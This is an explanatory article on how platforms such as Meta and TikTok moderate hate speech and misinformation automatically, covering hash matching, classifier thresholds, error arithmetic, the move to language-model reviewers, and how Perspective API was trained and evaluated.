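# Automated content moderation on online platforms: how classifiers detect hate speech and misinformation, how they change what is seen, and who answers for the results

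## What is automated content moderation, and what can it do to a post?

Automated content moderation is the use of software to find posts on online platforms that may break the law or the platform's own rules, and to decide, or help people decide, what happens to them. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, defines content moderation in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) as all efforts to "prevent, remove and reduce the visibility of certain content", which covers much more than deletion. Platforms design their processes to reduce how often people view prohibited content, and do not guarantee that nobody will see it.

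Platforms use software mainly because of the volume of content. EU law requires them to explain each decision to restrict a user's content in a "statement of reasons" and to send a copy to a public register. That register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, shows about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in a six-month period, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The total covers far more than hate speech and misinformation. Unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information are among the violations that platforms report most often.

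### Detection and action

Detection means checking whether a post may break a rule. Action is what the platform then does to the post or its author. Software can do either without the other. The form that platforms fill in for the EU register, set out in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, has separate fields for whether software detected the post and how far software made the decision.

A 2021 case illustrates the difference. An Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional artwork of woven shells, under the title "Kill the Indian / Save the Man". The title quotes an army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native American children. In the post, the artist wrote about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada, and said they hoped to raise awareness of a "horrific story".

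No user reported the post. Two automated models picked it out the next day, according to *Wampum belt*, a ruling by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta. One model analysed the content and was not very confident that it broke the hate speech rule. The other estimated from contextual signals that many people might see the post. Meta's system therefore sent it to a human reviewer, who wrongly removed it as hate speech. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer made the same mistake. Meta acknowledged the error and restored the post only after the Board had selected the case.

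JTA (2023) reported that Meta removed a post containing an interview with the rapper Ye, although it also included a video of a reporter condemning Ye's comments.

### The actions, from strongest to weakest

A platform's main options are to suspend the account, remove the post, filter it, demote it, cut off its advertising income, add a warning label or do nothing. In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the legal scholar Eric Goldman described dozens of measures that internet services have imposed, and argued that the debate should move beyond the choice between removing a post and leaving it up.

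Account suspension affects the person as well as the post. If Facebook had suspended the artist, the artist would have lost the use of the whole account over one picture. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, X (formerly Twitter) suspends accounts for repeated violations, or for breaking certain rules where the risk is significant, such as those against violent threats and fraud. X also has a milder, temporary restriction that lets users read their timelines but not post, repost or like.

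Removal takes down a single post. The wampum belt post had more than 4,000 views and more than 50 shares by the time it was removed. X hides the post behind a notice, and the author must either delete it or appeal before posting again. A platform can also block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. X may do this when an authority in that country sends a valid legal request.

Filtering leaves a post online but excludes it from certain feeds or hides it behind a click. X can drop a post from search results, trends and timelines, so people can find it only on the author's profile. Under that restriction, visitors to the artist's page would still have seen the belt, but strangers scrolling through a feed would not. X can also switch off replies, likes and reposts, which leaves the post readable but makes it harder to pass on.

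Demotion lowers a post's position in a ranked feed, search results or recommendations. The belt would still have appeared in some feeds, but further down, where fewer people look. Meta's *Taking action* explains that the company demotes some posts that do not quite meet its standard for removal. Ofcom notes that a platform may demote the same post for some users and not for others. The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen points out that people can see when their post is removed or their account is suspended, but often cannot detect a demotion. The artist might have noticed only a weak response. A restriction on visibility that the platform does not disclose to the user is known as a shadow ban.

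A platform can leave a post up but stop it from earning advertising income. The European Commission lists the suspension and termination of payments separately from restrictions on visibility, and X can keep advertisements away from a post whose reach it has limited. Someone who makes videos for a living might mind this more than a demotion, while an artist who earns nothing from the platform would be unaffected. The ranking of these actions is therefore only rough, since it is based on how much each one keeps a post from being seen.

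A warning label adds information and leaves the post in view. Facebook could have shown the belt with a note that its title quotes a historical slogan. A warning that covers the picture until the viewer clicks is a form of filtering. Labels are better suited to false claims than to insults, because a link to a reliable source can correct a false claim. X may label posts that contain misleading or disputed information, and Meta lets users in the United States add context to a post if they agree that the context is helpful.

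The last possibility is to leave the post up, which would have been right for the wampum belt but can also be a mistake. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up two posts that used emojis in a hateful way.

### Illegal, against the rules, or borderline

Illegal content is content that breaks a law. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives illegal hate speech, terrorist content and images of child sexual abuse as examples, but relies on other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. A post can therefore be illegal in one country but not in another.

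Ofcom found that platforms' own rules generally prohibit all illegal content plus whatever else the company considers harmful or undesirable. When a platform restricts a post in the EU, it must state whether it did so because the content was illegal or because it broke the terms of service. Meta removed the wampum belt post under its own hate speech rule.

A company can change its rules without any change in the law. In January 2025 Meta loosened its policy, and The Intercept (2025) obtained examples the company had prepared to explain the new limits. Users could now write that migrants are no better than vomit, but they still could not write that Muslims made them want to throw up, because Meta treats that as a claim that a group causes sickness. An earlier version of the policy, preserved in the change log of Meta's *Hateful conduct*, also listed phrases such as "I despise" and "I can't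 stand" among the banned expressions of contempt, but the current list does not include them. A system trained to enforce the earlier version would flag some posts that Meta now permits.

Borderline content comes close to breaking a rule without breaking it. Some platforms make it less visible, and Ofcom found that they may do the same to posts awaiting human review, sensational posts, conspiracy theories and clickbait. These platforms publish less about how they treat this material than about what they remove. The Oversight Board found that the wampum belt post as a whole was unambiguously not hate speech, though it might look borderline to someone who read only the belt's title.

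### Hate speech and misinformation

Whether a post is hate speech depends on whom it targets and what it means. Meta, which now uses the term "hateful conduct", prohibits direct attacks on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. The definition generally excludes attacks on concepts and institutions, so a user may condemn an immigration policy in terms that Meta would not allow against immigrants. Users may also repeat a slur or someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them, but Meta says it may remove the content if their intention is unclear.

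The speaker's identity can also matter. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI models on 300 posts, each containing one of three such slurs, and found that none reliably matched the judgement of people from the communities concerned.

Whether a post is misinformation depends on its factual accuracy, regardless of its tone or whether it attacks anyone. To recognise hate speech, a reviewer has to understand what the author meant and whom the words were aimed at, but recognising misinformation also requires knowledge of the world that the post may not contain. Many writers use "disinformation" only for falsehoods that people spread deliberately, though the EU register puts misinformation and disinformation under one heading.

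The difficulty with the wampum belt arises for both hate speech and misinformation, because anyone who rebuts a statement usually has to repeat it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected pairs of harmful statements and replies to them. In one pair, the first writer calls a Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the second repeats the phrase to say it is inaccurate. GPT-4, the best model they tested, wrongly classified about 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and about 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Newer models still make this mistake. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on a standard set of short artificial examples. All four scored above 95% overall, but one misclassified 27 of the 173 examples that quoted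 hate speech to challenge it.

### Basic terms

- A classifier is a model that takes a post and returns a score for how likely it is to break a given rule.
- A score is the number that the classifier returns, with a higher number meaning that a violation is more likely.
- A threshold is the score above which the platform takes a given action.
- A false positive is a post that the platform acted on although it broke no rule, like the wampum belt.
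- A false negative is a post that broke a rule and that the system missed, like the two emoji posts.
- Precision is the share of posts acted on that really broke the rule.
- Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the system caught.
- Prevalence is the share of views (or, where stated, of posts) that consists of rule-breaking content.

A platform that raises its threshold will usually make fewer false positives and more false negatives. Ofcom says companies have to decide how to balance the two, including whether to accept more of one kind of error to get fewer of the other. Meta made such a choice in January 2025, when it said it would cut back on automated scanning for every kind of violation and concentrate on serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said scanning for everything had led to too many mistakes, according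 to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

A classifier can also make one kind of error much less often than the other. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes a test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which the researchers masked the slurs so that only the surrounding words showed whether the writer was using a slur or objecting to it. The best classifier passed all 72 objections, but also 14 of the 72 posts that used a slur as abuse.

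Prevalence, unlike precision and recall, measures how much prohibited material people still see after moderation. A hateful post adds nothing to prevalence if nobody views it, but can add a lot if it spreads widely before removal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives both prevalence and the proactive detection rate, which is the share of the violating posts Meta acted on that the company found before any user reported them.

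### A short history

For many years platforms relied on word filters and hash matching, chiefly to deal with spam, child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Word filters catch posts containing listed terms, and hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already judged. Classifiers that learn from examples came into wide use in the late 2010s. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic sharply reduced the number of human moderators just as social media use and misinformation surged, and platforms turned to automation on a larger scale. EFF urged them to treat this as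 temporary, but it has since become normal. From about 2023 platforms also began to use large language models, which can judge a post against a written rule. Chance and Chang see the retirement of Perspective API, a scoring service that prominent platforms had used, as a sign of that shift.

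## What happens to a post between upload and decision?

Software checks a post when a user uploads it, and may check it again much later. It compares any picture or video with files that people have already judged, and scores the post against the rules it might break. Depending on the result, the platform removes the post, demotes it, sends it to a human reviewer or leaves it alone. The author may then receive a notice and can usually appeal. Meta's process is the easiest to describe because the Oversight Board questions the company about individual cases and publishes many of the answers.

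Meta's checks can begin before a post is published. When software detects that a user is about to publish something that may break a rule, Meta shows an alert so that the user can reword it. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered these alerts over 12 weeks in 2023, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

### Hash matching and the Colombian cartoon

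In hash matching, a file's fingerprint, called a hash, is a string of letters and digits. Copies of the same picture or video have identical or very similar hashes. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes several early uses. YouTube announced a matching system for copyrighted material in 2007, and in 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child sexual abuse. The method checks only whether a file resembles one in the bank, not what it means, so the result can be wrong if that file should not have been added.

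Meta calls its collections Media Matching Service banks, and each bank serves one policy or part of a policy. Meta can set a bank to delete matching files, cover them with a warning screen, or leave them up because reviewers have already found them harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan what is already on the platform.

In September 2020, while Colombians were protesting over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a bleeding person on the ground, above the Spanish words for "baton and kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a bank of content linked to criminal organisations. By then the post had three views, and nobody had reported it.

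A human reviewer put the cartoon in the bank by mistake, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), even though Meta requires two reviewers to agree before a picture enters this type of bank. The software then removed other users' copies without a person checking whether each one broke a rule. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. The user whose case reached the Board had lost because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on violence and incitement.

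A successful appeal restored one copy of the cartoon but left the entry in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies. The removals and successful appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but the company had still not reviewed the entry when the Board raised the case a month later. It restored the remaining copies and canceled users' penalties only after that.

The 98% figure covers a single bad entry, so it is weak evidence of how often hash matching goes wrong in general. The number of removals was higher than 215, because many users never appeal. Meta calculated the total but barred the Board from publishing it, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

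Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described a "circuit breaker" that some of its teams were adopting. It suspends a picture's entry in a bank after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals, so that staff can review the picture again. Staff can also move a harmless picture to an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. For some established banks, teams identify entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

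Meta declined to publish error rates for wrongly banked content, arguing that the figures could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about the system as a whole, but in the cartoon case the later steps did not correct the entry.

Leaving an image out of the bank can also do harm. In 2024 the Board ruled on two sexualised deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to its bank after seeing media reports about it. There were no such reports in the Indian case, and Meta did not add that image until the Board asked.

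### One score, several thresholds

Hash matching cannot find an insult that someone has just written. A platform needs a classifier for new material, and it usually sets several thresholds for the classifier's score. If scores run from 0 to 1, for example, a platform might remove posts above 0.95, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer, demote those between 0.50 and 0.70, and leave the rest alone. These numbers are invented, but Kayyali describes the same arrangement for hate speech classifiers, which have sent posts to reviewers at lower confidence and removed them automatically only at very high confidence.

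Review and removal have different thresholds because an unnecessary review takes a few moments of someone's time, while a wrong removal silences a user. Platforms are likely to remove child sexual abuse material immediately. They then share its hash with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, so that other platforms can find copies by matching.

A platform can also change which posts its software removes and which go to human reviewers. A Meta classifier trained to detect nudity removed an Instagram picture that showed symptoms of breast cancer, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top. Meta then made the software better at recognizing such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

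A platform can change its removal thresholds without changing its written rules. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including hate speech. The Oversight Board found that Meta became less likely to miss violations but also removed a great deal of harmless content about the conflict. One such post showed footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it based on a classifier score and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require much higher confidence before removing content.

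### Why rare violations are hard to remove accurately

If 1,000 of a million posts break a rule, a classifier with a fairly low threshold might catch 80% of them and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless posts. The platform would then remove 800 posts correctly and 999 by mistake. Fewer than half of its removals would be right, even though the classifier passes 99.9% of harmless posts.

At a higher threshold, the same classifier might catch 40% of the violations and wrongly flag only 0.004% of the harmless posts. Most removals would then be correct, but 600 violations would stay up.

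| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed (recall) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Harmless posts removed | 999 of 999,000 | 40 of 999,000 |
| Share of removals that are right (precision) | 44% | 91% |
| Violations left up | 200 | 600 |

The general formula is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of posts that break the rule. In the example p is 0.001, so there are 999 harmless posts for every violation, and a tiny error rate among them is enough to outnumber the correct removals. If one post in ten broke the rule, the lower threshold would produce 80,000 correct removals and 900 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. The classifier would be no better than before. It would simply have fewer harmless posts to get wrong.

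No threshold avoids both kinds of error, because the scores of harmless and violating posts overlap. A post that quotes an insult to condemn it may get a higher score than one that expresses hatred in coded language. A threshold low enough to catch the coded post will then also catch the quotation. A better classifier reduces the overlap, but when harmless posts outnumber violations by 999 to one, even a small overlap contains many harmless posts, and the platform has to choose which error it would rather make.

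None of this is visible in the classifier's overall accuracy. At the lower threshold it makes 1,199 errors in a million decisions, so it is 99.88% accurate, but a platform that removed nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Kayyali warns that a company can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several different measures.

The same arithmetic explains why platforms have employed so many reviewers. Of the 1,359 posts between the two thresholds, 400 break the rule and 959 do not. If the platform automatically removes only the posts above the higher threshold and sends those 1,359 to reviewers who never make a mistake, it makes 800 correct removals and 40 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. If the reviewers get one decision in ten wrong, precision is about 85%, still far better than the software's 44% at the lower threshold. Human review is expensive, however, because at this rate a billion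 posts would require almost 1.4 million decisions.

### The review queue

Reviewers cannot look at everything, so the platform has to decide what they see first. Meta's classifiers score a post for how likely it is to break a rule, how serious the violation would be and how widely the post may spread. One simple way to combine the three scores is to multiply them. For example, an insult that is 90% likely to be a violation, with a severity of 1 and an expected 200 views, gets a priority of 180. A possible threat that is only 30% likely to be a violation, but has a severity of 3 and an expected 50,000 views, gets a priority of 45,000. The reviewer sees the possible threat first, although it probably doesn't break a rule.

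This is roughly what happened to the wampum belt post. The confidence score from the model that analysed its content was not very high, but the other model predicted that many people would see it. Ranking by reach makes sense if the aim is to reduce how much prohibited content people see. But it also makes a popular, harmless post more likely to reach a reviewer, who may misjudge it.

The queue works only if the software recognises that a post may be a problem. In a case from Poland, a Facebook user posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's systems missed the reference to suicide, and the company left the post up until the Oversight Board intervened.

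A reviewer's decision can affect more than the post under review. If a reviewer adds a picture to an image bank, the decision applies to every copy the software finds. Reviewers' past decisions also help train the language models that Meta now uses for moderation, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

### Notice, appeal and the measurement of prevalence

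When a platform acts on a post, it may also record a violation against the account. Automated systems work so fast that an account can accumulate several violations and be disabled within a short time, which is one reason notices to users matter. The Oversight Board wants these notices to include the reason a post came down and whether a person or software made the decision.

An appeal lets the user supply context that the first decision lacked. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. In about eight in ten of them, users chose a new option to explain what they had meant. Users said they wanted to raise awareness in one in five of these explained appeals, or more than a million, and said the post was a joke in one in three. Some of these explanations were surely untrue, but they show how often users disagreed with Meta about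 what a post meant.

A platform can't tell from removals or appeals how much prohibited material its system missed. To estimate prevalence, it can take a random sample of views and have people judge the posts viewed, whether or not a classifier flagged them. If 50 out of 100,000 sampled views were of hate speech, the estimated prevalence is 0.05%.

Rarity also makes the prevalence estimate imprecise. With only 50 positive cases, the margin of error spans about 0.036% to 0.064%, so a fall from 0.05% to 0.04% in the next sample could be chance. The estimate also depends on the annotators and the rule they apply. A platform that loosens its rule will report a lower prevalence even if people see the same posts.

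### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Until recently, a post with a score in the uncertain middle range usually went to a person. Meta is now handing much of that work to large language models. In early 2025 it was using them for a second opinion on some content before acting. The US public radio station WYSU (2025) reported that in May the company wrote that the models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas".

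In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years", each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta would rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The systems would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would train and evaluate the systems and make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

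Meta reported that in early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said the new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages. But the results it listed concerned sexual solicitation, scams, impersonation and stolen accounts. None covered hate speech or misinformation, where the meaning of a post is more often in dispute.

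The change has been faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review and were due to handle 90% of them for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and was partly meant to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited better quality.

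Other outlets misreported these figures. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported a share of review requests as a share of employees. The two are different, since a company can automate most of its routine requests and keep people for the slow and difficult ones. Software already made most moderation decisions, so "half" means half of the minority that would otherwise have gone to a person. The Decoder dates the replacement of the first half to 2025, while the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026 and adds that people usually handle users' appeals.

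### What employees report, and what Meta's figures leave out

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the transition had been a "mess". Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaint that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. Employees also said users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed.

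Published accounts of the interviews disagree about the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs have cut half or two-thirds of the staff on some teams.

The bdnews24.com article also reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase is weak evidence about the new systems, because Meta announced their wider deployment only in March and the count could also have grown because more people reported cases to the group.

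Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. It presented these as results from its latest tests, although it had given the Financial Times the same figures in June. Meta did not say how often the human reviewers were wrong. If they were wrong in 10% of decisions, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7% for the systems, and if they were wrong in 20%, it would mean 17.4%. Similarly, finding 10% more violations could mean an increase in recall from 50% to 55%, or from 80% to 88%.

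It is also unclear which rules and languages the tests covered, who decided the right answers, and whether the human reviewers were hurried contractors or experienced specialists. "Mistakes" could mean only wrong removals, or also violations that the reviewer let through.

The average error rate may hide the problem the employees complained about. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases in every language. A model that replaces them makes mistakes in 8% of cases in the languages that account for 95% of the work, and in 22% of cases in the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but speakers of the smaller languages now face more than twice as many mistakes. Meta's figures and the employees' account could therefore both be true. In March, the Board's co-chairs had asked the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform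 across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

### Job cuts at TikTok

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and the company says automated technology accounted for over 97% of those removals (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). By that figure, people now do little of the removal work. The figure can't be used to work out how many violations the software missed, because the total excludes videos that stayed up.

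TikTok has meanwhile cut its moderation staff in several countries. The journalist Dan Israel (2026) reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that it dismissed 300 moderators in London in August 2025, shortly after cutting 300 jobs in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mainly in the moderation and safety department. A month later its US business said it would close a Nashville office that housed part of the moderation team, cutting 250 jobs, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.

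AI may not explain all of these cuts. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), TikTok described the July layoffs as a reorganisation to concentrate staff in a few hubs, and did not attribute them to automation. Israel also reports that platforms are moving some of the work to lower-cost countries. The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg report that put the Dublin cuts at about 300 jobs, less than half of Israel's figure.

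### The case for sparing reviewers

Lynda Ouazar, who moderated content at TikTok for three years, told Elton that the work involved watching pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Moderators watch this material so that others do not have to. In Kenya, Meta outsourced the job to a company that critics have called a sweatshop for its treatment of poorly paid staff. Software that reliably recognises such content spares people harm, and the Board's co-chairs count this among the main potential benefits of Meta's plan.

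The argument is strongest for hash matching. Once reviewers have judged a video of abuse, the software can remove the copies and nobody has to watch it again. The argument is also strong for new graphic material, where a reviewer often needs only a glance to recognise the violation but may remember the images for years.

The case for using automation to spare reviewers from traumatic material is much weaker for a disputed cartoon or a slur in an unfamiliar dialect. Such posts are rarely traumatic to look at, and a reviewer's knowledge of the language and country matters most in judging them. The Irish technology workers' union Data-CWU says the jobs at risk in Dublin include not only specialists in child abuse material and violent extremism, but also people who write TikTok's rules and experts on local languages and markets.

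## How does a trained classifier recognise hate speech?

The classical way to build a hate speech classifier is to have people judge a large number of posts, then train a model on those judgements to predict how people would judge other posts. The best-documented case is Perspective, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems.

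Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will shut down at the end of the month. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

### From definition to score

Developers start by defining what the classifier should find. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. This definition is broader than hate speech, since a user can be rude without attacking anyone's race or religion. Jigsaw's Perspective tool therefore also offers separate scores for identity attacks, threats, insults and profanity.

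Next, the developers collect posts and have people annotate them. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Perspective for which Jigsaw used 38 million annotated records, most of them in English. The records came from comments that publishers and platforms had sent to the service for scoring.

The annotators' instructions matter more than the published definition of toxicity, because the model learns only from the annotations. Hartmann and colleagues found that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason. A polite comment tedious enough to make people leave the discussion would therefore be toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

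Training has two stages. Jigsaw first took 4.6 billion comments and a large collection of web pages, hid short stretches of the text and trained the model to fill them in. This stage needs no annotations and gives the model a general grasp of how people write. In the second stage, the model converts each annotated comment into a list of numbers, h, and calculates a score from it:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

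The weights w and the constant b are adjustable, and the formula turns any result into a number between 0 and 1. A second formula measures how far the score s is from the annotation y, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless:

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

If annotators called a comment toxic, a score of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 produces a loss of 2.30. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all the comments. The standard version of the 2022 model had about 102 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

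The model learns any pattern that predicts the annotations, including accidental ones. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an early version gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender, because annotators had judged most training comments that mentioned them to be toxic.

Finally, the platform chooses a threshold. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes an experiment in which the neighbourhood network Nextdoor hid posts that scored 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half the participants.

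### What the score means

Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, defines the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. The score predicts how people will judge the comment and does not measure harm. A crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that only half of readers notice, even if the threat is far more dangerous.

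The score is not a reliable estimate of readers' reactions either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found that when Perspective rated comments 90% likely to be toxic, only 50% of participants agreed.

One possible reason is that Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a test set in which half the comments were toxic. Among comments scoring 0.9 in such a set, nine are toxic for every harmless one. If only one comment in a hundred on a forum is toxic, and the toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the test set, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 99 to one. Comments scoring 0.9 then include nine toxic ones for every 99 harmless ones, so only about 8% of them are toxic.

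Perspective also ignored everything after the first 501 characters of a comment, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. Jigsaw's published documentation did not mention this limit.

### Why the words are not enough

The same words can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. These invented examples show five ways in which that happens:

- **Quotation.** "My neighbour said 'your lot should go home' and I'm still shaking" reports abuse, but it contains the abuse word for word.
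- **Irony.** "Yes, my Syrian dentist is clearly here to destroy civilisation" mocks a prejudice by stating it. Irony can also be hostile, as when someone writes "such peaceful people" under a report of a bombing.
- **Coded terms.** If the members of a forum agree to call a minority "the tourists", then "too many tourists on our street" is an attack that outsiders will miss.
- **Images.** "Time to take out the rubbish" is harmless above a photo of bin bags and dehumanising above a photo of a refugee family.
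- **The speaker.** "Morning, cripples!" may be affectionate when a disabled woman writes it to her friends. From a stranger on a disability charity's page, it is abuse.

Perspective receives a short text without the author, the target, the picture or the earlier conversation, so it must give both versions of each of the last two examples the same score. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed research showing that it often flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), and that it also missed hatred that readers could recognise only with background knowledge.

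A platform could give a classifier more context, but the annotators would need that context too. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* describes controlled experiments in which context significantly affected people's judgements. If annotators judge a reply without the comment it answers, the model learns to reproduce judgements they might have changed after reading the whole exchange.

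### When annotators disagree

Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments, and the raters disagreed in some way about 85% of them. The researchers had chosen more comments from the range where a pilot had found the most disagreement, so the figure for ordinary comments is probably lower.

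Some of the disagreement came from differences between the participants. With other factors held constant, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic compared with those who did not. For example, if other participants called 30% of a set of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ participants would call about 41% toxic.

Developers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. In a set of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released, a comment is labelled 1 if most annotators called it toxic and 0 otherwise, according to the description on TensorFlow's website. A vote cancels out some careless mistakes, and a platform needs a single decision in the end, but the vote also discards how many annotators disagreed. If three out of ten annotators call a post hateful, training on all ten judgements pushes the classifier's score towards 0.3. Training on the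 majority vote pushes it towards 0, as it would for a post that no annotator called hateful.

The three people in the minority may be the only ones who recognised a coded insult. If they belong to the group under attack and the other seven do not, a majority vote removes the most informed judgements from the training data. Jigsaw later released the individual annotations for another collection of comments, and its researchers suggested that weighting annotators by expertise or background could make models more accurate, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

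Kumar and colleagues set a separate threshold for each participant, which improved accuracy by 86% on average. Personal thresholds would suit a filter that users control for their own feeds, but would not help a platform decide whether to remove a post for everyone.

Disagreement also makes test results harder to interpret. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 400 machine-written texts, and compared the majority judgement with a vote among six AI systems. The two matched on 87% of all the texts, and on 276 of the 281 (98%) where all three people agreed. That leaves about 72 matches among the 119 disputed texts, or 61%, not much better than chance.

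Some tests leave out disputed posts. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, excluded posts without a majority annotation from two of the four datasets they used. Scores on such datasets are weak evidence of how well a classifier handles the posts that people find hardest to judge.

### Testing one ability at a time

A functional test checks whether a classifier can handle one particular kind of statement. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents 29 such tests, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, such as threats or slurs. The other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants".

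The researchers wrote templates and filled in the names of seven groups, so they could also check whether a classifier protected some groups better than others. Five annotators judged every case. The researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended answer, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

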